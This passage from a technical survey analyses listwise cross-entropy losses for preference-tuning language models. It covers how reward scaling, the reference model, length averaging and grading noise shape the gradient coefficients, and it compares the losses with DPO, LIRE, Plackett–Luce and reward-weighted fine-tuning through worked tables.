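As Kaddour points out, an experiment that varies the list length under standardisation therefore changes two things at once: a longer list is more likely to contain a success, and a lone success in a longer list produces a sharper target.

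Qu and colleagues tried three settings for α, each matching an existing reinforcement learning method: the standard deviation of the rewards in the list, their mean, and a constant 1. The standard deviation matches group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which weights each response by its standardised reward. The next table shows the total target probability of the correct responses in a list of eight with pass-or-fail rewards.

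| Correct responses | α = 1 | α = standard deviation | α = mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Dividing by the mean reward makes the target sharpest on hard prompts, where successes are rare. Dividing by the standard deviation sharpens it on both very hard and very easy prompts. No setting was best on every task Qu and colleagues tried.

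After standardising, the exact temperature seems to matter less, at least on simple problems. Kaddour divided the standardised rewards by a further temperature and trained a small transformer to reverse ten-token sequences. With temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the model took 72, 67, 96, 141 and 260 steps respectively to reach 1% error, and every run finished at 1% or below. The rewards came from an exact check, so the test does not show how temperature interacts with noisy grades.

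### Ties and noisy rewards

A softmax over the grades gives tied responses equal targets, and so does dividing each grade by the sum of the grades. With a one-hot target, if several responses tie for the top grade, the developer has to choose one or split the weight between them.

Standardisation divides by the standard deviation, so lists in which every response has the same reward need a separate rule because their standard deviation is zero. Kaddour sets all the standardised rewards in such a list to zero. The target then equals the old model's probabilities over the list, and the first update from that list changes nothing. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, apply the listwise cross-entropy loss to image generators and robot controllers, and skip any list whose rewards differ by no more than a small threshold. A threshold above the grader's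 typical error would also remove lists whose rewards differ only because of grading noise.

In Chen and colleagues' method, a list whose responses are all tied has a uniform target. The reference model matches this target exactly because all its scores are zero. Later in training, such a list pulls the responses' likelihood ratios back towards one another, which mildly restrains the model from drifting.

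Grading noise has more effect when α is small. Suppose one response is truly better than another by one point, and grading errors give the measured gap a standard deviation of 1. The measured order is then wrong about 16% of the time. Without noise, the better response has a target probability of 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.99995 at α = 0.1. Averaged over the noise, these targets become 0.70 and 0.84. The loss is linear in the target, so over many noisy lists the model trains towards these averages. A small α therefore sharpens the target much less than the formula suggests, and when the measured order is wrong, it puts most of the target probability on the worse response.

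Standardising amplifies noise when the responses are equally good. Suppose eight responses deserve the same grade, and a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. With α fixed at 1, the response with the largest positive error typically gets a target of 0.127, barely above the even share of 0.125. Standardising stretches the errors and raises that target to about 0.4. Errors in single comparisons affect the labels of Liu and colleagues less, because each label averages eight comparisons.

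### Three kinds of score

The score can be the raw log-likelihood of a response, its log ratio to a fixed reference model, or its log ratio to the sampling policy. Kaddour uses the raw log-likelihood. *LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses it, divided by a temperature T. *LIRE* applies a softmax to the rewards to put them on a common scale, then maximises the average reward under the list probabilities instead of minimising a cross-entropy.

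| Method | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | log π / T | none; maximises average reward |
| Kaddour | log π | old model's list probabilities × exp(standardised reward), normalised |
| Chen and colleagues | β log(π/π_ref) | softmax of r/α |
| Liu and colleagues | β log(π/π_ref) | labels divided by their sum |
| Qu and colleagues | log(π/π_b), with π_b the sampling policy | softmax of r/α plus the score before the update |

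Either the score or the target must include the reference model. If the score is β log π and the target is a softmax of r/α, where r is the reward, the ideal policy is proportional to exp(r/(αβ)), which doesn't depend on the reference model. This policy gives two responses with equal rewards the same probability, even if one is fluent and the other is a string the reference model would almost never write.

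Chen and colleagues tested the effect of removing the reference model from their score. Performance on MT-bench, a set of 80 chat questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten, fell from 7.63 to 4.65. The model had scored 6.45 before this training, so training without the reference made it worse. Its measured KL divergence from the reference was 4.39, compared with 0.47 when the score included the reference. Adding a term for ordinary supervised training brought the MT-bench score back up to 7.15.

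Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained Llama 2 on pairs without fine-tuning it first. The model could collapse into repeated, meaningless words. They didn't see this with longer lists or with a model that was already instruction-tuned. Adding a supervised term with a weight of 0.02 also raised their win rate from 80% to 85%, but the gain disappeared at 0.03. Kaddour's method can use raw log-likelihoods because its target includes the old model's probabilities, and training went much worse in a test that left those probabilities out.

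The meaning of α also depends on whether the reference model is fixed or changes during training. With a fixed reference, α and β determine the final policy. Qu and colleagues use the previous round's model as the reference, so each round adds to the tilt towards reward. They prove that, with exact updates over all possible responses, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π₀ exp(t r/α), where π₀ is the initial model.

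In the earlier toy case, one round at α = 1 raises the probability of the best response from 0.10 to 0.34. Two rounds raise it to 0.66, and five raise it to 0.98. Here α sets the size of each step, and nothing in the loss keeps the model near π₀ over many rounds.

### The same solution by different updates

As the second derivation showed, the resulting policy is the same whether the old model is in the target or in the score. The methods of Kaddour and of Qu and colleagues therefore have the same solution if they use the same α, treat length the same way and sample from the model before the update. In Qu and colleagues' method, the samples can also come from an older model without changing the solution, because that model's likelihood appears in both the score and the target and cancels.

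The updates along the way differ. The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's score is p − q, so a gradient descent step changes the score in proportion to q − p. The next table shows these updates at α = 1, without standardising, for three responses where only the least likely one is correct.

| Response | Old model's list probability | Reward | q − p with raw log-likelihoods | q − p with log ratios |
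|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +0.13 | +0.24 |

With log ratios, every response starts with a softmax probability of 1/3, so the two wrong responses get the same push. With raw log-likelihoods, the more likely wrong response gets a larger push than the other, and the push towards C is about half as strong as with log ratios.

Raw log-likelihoods also count frequency twice, since a likely response appears more often in the sample and each copy gets more weight. In the toy case, the model produces C 10% of the time. In the sample of ten (six copies of A, three of B and one of C), the single copy of C starts with a list probability of 0.02 if the scores are raw log-likelihoods and 0.1 if they are log ratios.

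### Length

The difference between the two updates becomes extreme for long responses. If three responses have summed log-likelihoods of −80, −95 and −110, a softmax gives them probabilities of 0.9999997, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and about 10⁻¹³.

Suppose only the second response is correct and the scores are raw sums. With standardised rewards, Kaddour's target multiplies the response's odds by 8.3, but its starting probability is so small that q − p is only about 0.000002. If the scores are instead log ratios to the sampling policy, they start at zero for all three responses, so the second response starts at 0.33 with a target of 0.81. This makes q − p about 200,000 times larger. With raw sums, the gradient nearly vanishes whichever response is correct.

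Gaps this large are common. At an average log-likelihood of −0.2 per token (a probability of about 0.82), responses of 400, 475 and 550 tokens would have total log-likelihoods of −80, −95 and −110. Averaging over tokens would give all three the same score.

| Score | Starting list probabilities | q − p for the correct second response |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | ≈ 1, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000002 |
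| Summed log-likelihood divided by 10 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Average log-likelihood per token | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Log ratio to the sampling policy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 |

Optimisers such as AdamW rescale gradients, which would partly compensate if the gradients were small for every list. But lists whose responses have similar likelihoods produce gradients many thousands of times larger and would dominate any batch they appeared in.

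Kaddour sums log-likelihoods over tokens in the experiments with small transformers. Their sequences have about ten tokens, so the sums stay fairly close together, and some of the experiments compare candidates for a single next token, where length has no effect. For the runs with models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, Kaddour doesn't specify whether the log-likelihoods are summed or averaged. Those models did learn, which would be hard to explain if the runs used raw sums over responses of several hundred tokens, but this is only indirect evidence of averaging.

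The other papers are clearer about their definitions. Zhu and colleagues define a response's likelihood as a product over tokens, so their score is a sum over tokens divided by T. They tried values of T from 1 to 20 on dialogue data with four responses per prompt, and the win rates were about 80% at T = 1 and T = 2, 86% at 5 and 10, and 76% at 20. One reason for the improvement at 5 and 10 may be that dividing by these values stops the most likely response from taking nearly all the list probability, as in the example above.

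Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also write their scores in terms of whole-response likelihoods. The published loss function from Chen and colleagues takes one log-likelihood per response, so it would run on either sums or averages of token log-likelihoods. Qu and colleagues explicitly average over tokens.

With averaging, though, a long wrong answer loses less probability per token than a short one with the same p − q. Ma and colleagues show that if a score is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, each term's gradient is its weight times p − q. Each token therefore gets 1/550 of p − q in a 550-token response and 1/50 in a 50-token response.

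Averaging also changes the solution. If the average log ratio must equal r/(αβ) plus a constant C, the log-likelihood of the whole response has to move by its length times that amount:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+|y|\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha\beta}+C(x)\right),$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is no longer the solution of the penalised objective, because the tilt now depends on length. The argument by Qu and colleagues that their restricted problem approaches the full one as K grows applies to summed log-likelihoods, not to the averages in their definition of the score.

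Their averaged scores are also unlikely to reach the target within one round of training, because Qu and colleagues clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token to between 0.8 and 1.2, and a token outside those limits contributes no further gradient. Suppose one response in eight is correct, every token in it reaches the upper limit, and every token in the other seven reaches the lower limit. The average log ratios then differ by log 1.5, about 0.41, whereas the standardised target requires a difference of 3.0. The correct response's list probability rises from 0.125 to only 0.18, against a target of 0.75, and the gradient on its score falls by only 8%. The gradient of an exact projection shrinks as the model approaches its target, but that shrinking can have little effect here.

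### Setting α and β together

In the versions with a fixed reference model, the ideal policy depends only on the product αβ, but training also depends on the individual values of α and β. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal gap between their log-likelihood ratios is 10 both with α = 1, β = 0.1 and with α = 0.1, β = 1. The table shows β(q − p), the push on the better response's log-likelihood, as the actual gap grows.

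| Gap in log-likelihood ratios | α = 1, β = 0.1 | α = 0.1, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a small α and a large β, the gradient starts large but almost vanishes well before training reaches the solution. With a large α and a small β, it starts smaller and declines steadily. Since training usually stops after a fixed amount of data, the two settings can produce quite different models.

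Chen and colleagues chose defaults of 0.01 for both α and β, with responses that GPT-4 had rated from 0 to 10, and these settings made the solution unreachable. At that α, a one-point difference in rating makes the target practically one-hot. Matching that target requires a score gap of 100, which at β = 0.01 means a gap of 10,000 in the log-likelihood ratios. After one pass through the data, the model's KL divergence from the reference was only 0.47, so the length of training and the learning rate must have determined how far it moved. The product αβ = 0.0001 is therefore not the effective strength of the penalty in this training run.

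Chen and colleagues also varied α from 0.01 to 3.33 and β from 0.0003 to 1, and found that MT-bench scores were more sensitive to β. The rating scale may partly explain this. For responses rated at least one point apart, α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 both give nearly one-hot targets, so varying α over this part of its range barely changed the training signal. By contrast, every change in β alters both the size of the gradient and how far the model has to move before its list probabilities match the target.

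The scale β also determines how far the flat targets that Liu and colleagues used move the ideal policy from the reference. Dividing labels by their sum is the same as taking a softmax of their logarithms, so the ideal policy is proportional to the reference probability times the label raised to the power 1/β. With their β of 0.05, that power is 20. If the ranking of eight responses is known with certainty, the best has a label of 15/16 and the second best 13/16. Their targets are close, at 0.23 and 0.20, but the ideal policy would multiply the reference odds of the best over the second best by about 17.

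## The gradient: how the cross-entropy loss moves probability within the list

The updates in the tables above all follow from the derivative of the listwise cross-entropy loss with respect to each response's log-likelihood. This derivative is $\beta(p_i-q_i)$, where $\beta$ is the score scale, $p_i$ is the response's list probability and $q_i$ is its target probability. Training therefore raises the likelihood of a response whose list probability is below its target and lowers the likelihood of one whose list probability is above it.

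### Deriving the coefficient

Write $\ell_i$ for the log-likelihood $\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, so that $s_i=\beta(\ell_i-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x))$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives $\log p_i=s_i-\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The targets sum to one, so substituting this into the loss leaves

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i s_i+\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j}.$$

The derivative of the sum on the left with respect to $s_i$ is $-q_i$. The derivative of the logarithm on the right is $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, which is $p_i$. The score changes by $\beta$ for each unit of log-likelihood, so the chain rule gives the gradient coefficient:

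$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=p_i-q_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}=\beta(p_i-q_i).$$

The gradient for the model's parameters adds up the log-likelihood gradients of the responses, each multiplied by its coefficient:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-q_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The derivation treats the targets as constants. Methods that put the old model's probabilities into the target must therefore freeze them before the update.

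The formula dates back to ListNet. For a ranking model that scores each document by a weighted sum of its features, *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) gives the update as the softmax of the scores minus the softmax of the labels, multiplied by the features for each document and then summed over the documents.

Training can push down a response even when its reward is high, because the sign of the coefficient depends on how much list probability the response already has. *Chaos in the Text* (2026), which concerns search engines that handle both text and images, derives this for a query with several relevant images that share the target equally: training lowers the score of a relevant image once it has more than its share. The same can happen to correct answers. Suppose two responses are correct and two are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, and α is 0.5. The targets are 0.44 for each correct response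 and 0.06 for each wrong one. If the list probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 for the correct responses and 0.1 for each wrong one, then at β = 1 the coefficients are +0.16, −0.24, +0.04 and +0.04. Training pushes the first correct response down four times as hard as either wrong one, and most of the probability it loses goes to the other correct response.

### Bounds, cancellation and the resting point

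Since $p_i$ and $q_i$ both lie between 0 and 1, no coefficient can exceed β in size. Qu and colleagues also show that, for β = 1, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 2. These bounds limit the effect of a wildly wrong grade. If a faulty grader gives one of four responses a reward of 1,000, that response's target is almost 1 and its coefficient at the start is −0.75β, the same as if the reward had been 20 points above the others. A method that multiplies each log-likelihood gradient by the reward would take a step hundreds of times too large.

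This limit applies to the coefficients, not to the whole gradient. Each coefficient multiplies the gradient of a response's log-likelihood, and that gradient is a sum over tokens, so it can be large for a long response.

The coefficients sum to zero, because the list probabilities and the targets both sum to one. Anything that contributes equally to every response's log-likelihood therefore cancels. For example, suppose all the responses open with the same sentence. The log-probability of that sentence is part of every log-likelihood, and its gradient is multiplied by

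$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-q_i)=0.$$

The gradient terms for the responses' shared opening cancel, so the model learns only from the tokens after the responses diverge. Qu and colleagues compare this cancellation to a control variate, a term that statisticians subtract from an estimate to reduce its noise.

The cancellation is exact only when the score sums over tokens. If the score is an average over tokens, the shared sentence has more weight in a short response than in a long one. For example, if a correct response has 50 tokens and a wrong one has 550, with rewards of 1 and 0, α = β = 1 and equal scores, the coefficients on the two scores are −0.231 and +0.231. The coefficient on the log-probability of each token in the shared opening is then −0.231/50 + 0.231/550, or about −0.004, so training makes the opening more likely only because the correct response is shorter.

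All the coefficients are zero exactly when $p=q$. Kaddour proves this for the probabilities over the list, but a model's parameters can also stop changing when $p \neq q$. In the one-parameter model described earlier, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, training on the full list stops when $p-q$ is about −0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. Raising the first two responses would still reduce the loss, but the single parameter can raise one only by lowering the other, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

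### Convex in the scores, not in the parameters

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function has no local minimum higher than its global one. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?*, set out the second derivatives of the softmax loss, which show that it is convex in the scores. Moving the scores along a direction $v=(v_1,\dots,v_K)$ gives a curvature of

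$$\sum_i p_i v_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the variance of $v$ when response $i$ has probability $p_i$, so it is never negative. It is zero only if every $v_i$ is the same, in which case moving along $v$ adds the same constant to all the scores and leaves the list probabilities unchanged. The curvature doesn't depend on the targets, so the loss is convex whatever the rewards are. Pu and colleagues also give the largest possible curvature, 1/2, so gradient descent on the scores lowers the loss at any step size below 4.

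Pu and colleagues stress that a loss that is convex in the scores need not be convex in the parameters of a deep network. For example, suppose a very small network has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, whose product is the difference between two scores, and the target gives the first response a probability of 1. The loss is 0.31 at both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$, but 0.69 at their midpoint, $a=b=0$. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so training that started there would never change the parameters, even though the first response has a list probability of 0.5 and a target of 1.

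The loss remains convex if each score is a weighted sum of fixed features and only the weights change. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that the matrix of second derivatives is then a covariance matrix of the features, so the curvature is never negative. The result extends to models that assign each whole response a probability proportional to the exponential of such a sum, because the normalising constant cancels from score differences, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses models of this kind. The result does not extend to ordinary language models, even if developers train only the last layer, because these models normalise at every token and the normalising constants depend on the preceding text, which differs between responses.

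### Which responses rise first

At the start of training from the reference model, a response rises if its target is above the equal share of $1/K$. Substituting the softmax formula for the target and taking logarithms turns this into a condition on the reward:

$$r_i>\alpha\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j/\alpha}\right).$$

For rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 at α = 1, the threshold is the logarithm of 2.87, about 1.05. The targets are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, and with β = 1 the coefficients are −0.394, +0.013, +0.163 and +0.218. Training therefore starts by slightly lowering the probability of the second-best response, although its reward of 1 is well above the mean of 0.5. This happens because the exponential gives the best response so much of the target that the second best gets less than an equal share of 0.25.

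At α = 2, the second response initially rises instead. The threshold falls to 0.80, and the coefficients become −0.205, −0.026, +0.083 and +0.148.

| α | Threshold reward | Starting coefficient of the response with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | −0.011 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.026 |
| 1.13 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.05 | +0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | +0.133 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | +0.250 |

The threshold approaches the mean reward as α grows and the highest reward as α shrinks. It is never below the mean, and never more than $\alpha\log K$ below the highest reward. With four responses and Chen and colleagues' default α of 0.01, the threshold is therefore within 0.014 points of the list's highest rating on a ten-point scale. Training on such a list starts by raising the top-rated response and any tied with it, and lowering all the others. If the scores start equal, a loss based on the reverse KL would put the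 threshold at the mean reward for any α.

If rewards are pass-or-fail and a list contains both passes and failures, the threshold lies strictly between the two rewards. The first update therefore raises the probability of every pass within the list and lowers that of every failure.

### Following the list over several steps

The next table follows the same four responses at α = β = 1. It treats the scores as free variables and updates them by gradient descent with a step size of 1. In a real model, the scores depend on shared parameters and can't move independently, so the table shows how the loss alone would move them, not how they would move in training.

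| Step | p, reward 2 | p, reward 1 | p, reward 0 | p, reward −1 | Coefficient, reward 1 | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | +0.013 | 0.439 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.195 | +0.002 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.156 | −0.013 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.129 | −0.024 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.098 | −0.034 | 0.041 |
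| 10 | 0.626 | 0.211 | 0.096 | 0.067 | −0.026 | 0.014 |
| Target | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |

The second response's score hardly moves in the first two steps, but the best response's score rises so much that the second response's list probability drops below its target of 0.237. The second response's coefficient then turns negative and stays negative, so its score rises. Its list probability keeps falling for a few more steps, because the best response's score is still rising faster, and then recovers.

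Two conditions determine the final scores. The coefficients sum to zero, so each step leaves the sum of the scores at zero. At the solution, the scores must also differ by the same amounts as the rewards. The final scores are therefore 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are the rewards minus their mean. The second response ends with a higher score than it started with, so the initial push downwards was temporary. That push matters most when training takes only one or two steps on each list.

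The worst response's list probability converges the most slowly. After ten steps, it is still twice its target, although the KL divergence has fallen by 97%. The loss has very little curvature in the direction of an unlikely response, so near the target each step removes only about 4% of the remaining gap.

### One-hot targets

With a one-hot target, the best response's coefficient is $-\beta(1-p_{\text{best}})$, and every other response has a coefficient of $\beta p_i$. The loss pushes the other responses down in proportion to their current list probabilities, regardless of their rewards. If four responses have equal scores and β = 1, the coefficients are −0.75 for the best and +0.25 for each of the others.

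Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used this loss to train language models that recommend products. Each list held one item the user had chosen and several random items. They emphasise that the loss concentrates on "hard negatives", losing items that the model still scores highly. If the chosen item has a list probability of 0.4 and the random items have 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, the most probable random item receives two thirds of the downward push.

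Chen, Tan and colleagues describe hard negatives as the items that the model is more likely to recommend, but a log-ratio score measures how much a response's probability has risen since training began. At the first update, every losing response therefore gets the same push, whether the model produces it constantly or almost never. Chen, Tan and colleagues note that the two meanings coincide when the reference model gives every item about the same probability. General-purpose models writing free text give different responses very different probabilities.

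*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) also describes DPO as using a one-hot target over two responses. Both gradient coefficients in DPO have the same size, β times the list probability of the rejected response. That probability is one half at the start of training and shrinks smoothly as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

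With a one-hot target, the gradient never reaches zero, because a softmax never gives any response a probability of exactly 1. The score gap between the best response and the others keeps growing, though more and more slowly. Suppose a list of four starts from equal scores, the scores are free to move, and training takes very small steps. The gap is 3.4 when the step sizes add up to 10, 5.9 at 100, 8.3 at 1,000 and 10.6 at 10,000. A gap can grow without limit even when the evidence for it is weak. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the limit for DPO when the data contain only one judgement of each pair: the reward gap goes to infinity, and the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one goes to zero.

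A target with α above zero stops this growth, and it pulls scores back together if they are too far apart. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) describes this as a flaw in ListNet. In its example, two documents are rated 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 rank them correctly but give a loss of 5.11, while scores of 1 and 2 rank them wrongly and give a loss of only 1.04. The objection is sound for a search engine, where only the order of the results matters. But a language model's scores also determine how often it produces each response, and a gap of 19 where the rewards imply a gap of 1 would move it much too far from the reference model.

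### All-pairs DPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning

Developers with a graded list have two simple alternatives. They can sum the DPO losses over every pair of responses, or use reward-weighted fine-tuning, which weights each response's log-likelihood by its target probability $q_i$ and minimises $-\sum_i q_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. The table compares the starting coefficients for rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with β = 1. Soft-label DPO labels each pair with the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the rewards, instead of 1 for the better response and 0 for the other.

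| Loss | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise, α = 1 | −0.394 | +0.013 | +0.163 | +0.218 | 0 |
| Listwise, α = 2 | −0.205 | −0.026 | +0.083 | +0.148 | 0 |
| Listwise, one-hot target | −0.750 | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.250 | 0 |
| All-pairs DPO, hard labels | −1.500 | −0.500 | +0.500 | +1.500 | 0 |
| All-pairs DPO, soft labels | −1.064 | −0.381 | +0.381 | +1.064 | 0 |
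| Reward-weighted fine-tuning, α = 1 | −0.644 | −0.237 | −0.087 | −0.032 | −1 |

At the start of training, all-pairs DPO pushes the better response in each pair up by 0.5 and the worse one down by 0.5, and these pushes add up across pairs. With four responses, the best wins three comparisons, so its coefficient in the loss gradient is −1.5, where a negative sign means the response is pushed up. The second-best wins two and loses one, so its coefficient is −0.5. These coefficients depend only on the order of the rewards.

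The coefficients also grow with the length of the list, because each response takes part in $K-1$ comparisons. A response's coefficient can be as large as $\beta(K-1)$, or $15\beta$ in a list of sixteen. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs reduces all the coefficients by the same factor.

The listwise coefficient can be split into pairs too, which helps to explain why the two losses treat the second response differently. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one,

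$$p_i-q_i=\sum_{j\neq i}(p_i q_j-p_j q_i).$$

When all scores are equal, each pair of responses contributes a quarter of the difference between their targets. At α = 1, the comparison with the best response adds 0.102 to the second response's coefficient. The comparisons with the third and fourth subtract 0.037 and 0.051, so the total is +0.013. In all-pairs DPO, every comparison counts the same, so the two comparisons the second response wins outweigh the one it loses.

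With hard labels, the all-pairs DPO loss has no stationary point at finite scores. Whatever their current values, spreading the scores further apart in the order of the rewards lowers every pair's loss, and so lowers the total. Chen and colleagues are therefore right, for hard labels, that DPO on all pairs lacks their method's guarantee of converging to the ideal policy.

The objection does not apply to soft labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, averaged over the judgements that raters would give, DPO weights each pair by the true preference probability minus the model's. The coefficient of response $i$, summed over pairs, is then

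$$\beta\sum_{j\neq i}\left[\sigma(s_i-s_j)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\alpha}\right)\right].$$

This is zero when the scores equal $r/\alpha$ plus a constant, which also minimises the listwise loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution when the data are a table of pairwise preference probabilities, although the solution generally has no closed form. If a model can match every target, soft-label DPO and the listwise loss therefore lead to the same policy through different updates. The resulting policies can differ if the model cannot match every target or if training stops early.

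Reward-weighted fine-tuning differs more fundamentally because its coefficients, $-q_i$, sum to −1 instead of 0, as Qu and colleagues point out. Training therefore raises the probability of every response in the list, including the worst. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and have the same reward, each has a coefficient of −1/8, and training makes all eight more likely. With the listwise loss, the coefficients for that list all start at zero.

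With β = 1, reward-weighted fine-tuning equals the listwise loss plus one extra term and a constant:

$$-\sum_i q_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=L-\log\sum_j\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The extra term rewards the model for making the listed responses more likely as a group, whether they are good or bad. It adds $-p_i$ to each coefficient, which cancels the $p_i$ in $p_i-q_i$ and removes the part that would have lowered the probability of over-represented responses.

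Kaddour makes a related criticism of advantage-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method that also fixes a weight for each sample, that its gradient does not vanish when the model matches the target. This is true of any single list, but the average gradient over many lists does reach zero, because a model's probabilities over all possible responses sum to one and raising some lowers others. Even then, the gradients from individual lists point in different directions and cancel only on average, so small batches keep changing the model. With the listwise loss, the gradient is zero for every list once the model matches every target. When Qu and colleagues replaced their listwise loss with the reward-weighted one and kept the same targets, performance on mathematics problems dropped sharply.

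## Other losses over the same list

Several other losses use the same rewards and list of responses as the listwise cross-entropy loss. Zhu and colleagues maximise the average reward under the list probabilities, while Ji and colleagues minimise the reverse KL, from model to target. The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the responses. LiPO-λ, which Liu and colleagues recommend, weights each pair by its effect on a ranking metric. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) propose Diffusion LAIR, which fixes the weights of the first cross-entropy step and adds a penalty that limits how far the scores can move.

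The table gives each loss's gradient coefficients for the four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The coefficients are calculated with all scores equal and with α, β and Zhu and colleagues' temperature T set to 1. The last column shows where the scores end up if they can move freely.

| Loss | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.394 | +0.013 | +0.163 | +0.218 | r/α plus a constant |
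| Average reward | −0.375 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.375 | gaps grow without limit |
| Average reward, softmaxed rewards | −0.098 | +0.003 | +0.041 | +0.054 | gaps grow without limit |
| Reverse KL | −0.375 | −0.125 | +0.125 | +0.375 | r/α plus a constant |
| Plackett–Luce | −0.750 | −0.417 | +0.083 | +1.083 | gaps grow without limit |
| LiPO-λ, model's ranking correct | −0.279 | −0.011 | +0.101 | +0.188 | gaps grow without limit |
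| LAIR | −0.394 | +0.013 | +0.163 | +0.218 | proportional to q − 1/K |

All these losses except LAIR depend only on differences between scores, so their coefficients sum to zero throughout training. Qu and colleagues prove this for any differentiable divergence between the target and the list probabilities.

### Average reward under the list probabilities

Zhu and colleagues' method, LIRE, minimises

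$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i r_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Raising one score raises that response's list probability and lowers the others. The derivative of $p_k$ with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$ when $k=i$ and $-p_kp_i$ otherwise, so the gradient coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}=-\frac{p_i(r_i-\bar r)}{T},\qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j.$$

Training pushes a response up if its reward is above the current average, which increases as training succeeds. When the best of the four responses holds 80% of the list probability and the others share the rest equally, the average is 1.6, so training pushes down the response with reward 1. The loss keeps falling until the best response has all the list probability, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the next.

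The factor $p_i$ means that a good response with a tiny list probability hardly rises, for example when the best response has a list probability of 0.01 and the other three have 0.33 each.

| Loss | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.634 | +0.093 | +0.243 | +0.298 |
| Average reward | −0.020 | −0.323 | +0.007 | +0.337 |

Cross-entropy raises the best response with a coefficient close to that response's full target of 0.644. The average-reward loss uses a coefficient about 30 times smaller for the best response, and one 16 times larger than that for the second-best. Adding a fixed amount to a log-likelihood multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, so doubling a probability of 0.01 adds little to the average reward.

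Zhu and colleagues compare LIRE's gradient with DPO's for two responses. DPO's coefficient is proportional to the list probability of the rejected response, so it is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. LIRE's is proportional to $p_1p_2(r_1-r_2)$, which is largest when the probabilities are equal and close to zero when either response has nearly all the probability. With a reward gap of 1 and β = T = 1, if the better response has a list probability of 0.01, the coefficients are 0.99 for DPO and 0.0099 for LIRE.

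This matters more for LIRE because it uses raw log-likelihoods, which can differ greatly at the start of training. The published code sums them over tokens and sets T to 2. If a correct response's log-likelihood is 20 below a wrong one's, its list probability is 0.00005 and its coefficient is about 0.00002. With T = 10, these would be 0.12 and 0.011. The coefficient would be more than 450 times larger, even though it is divided by a higher temperature.

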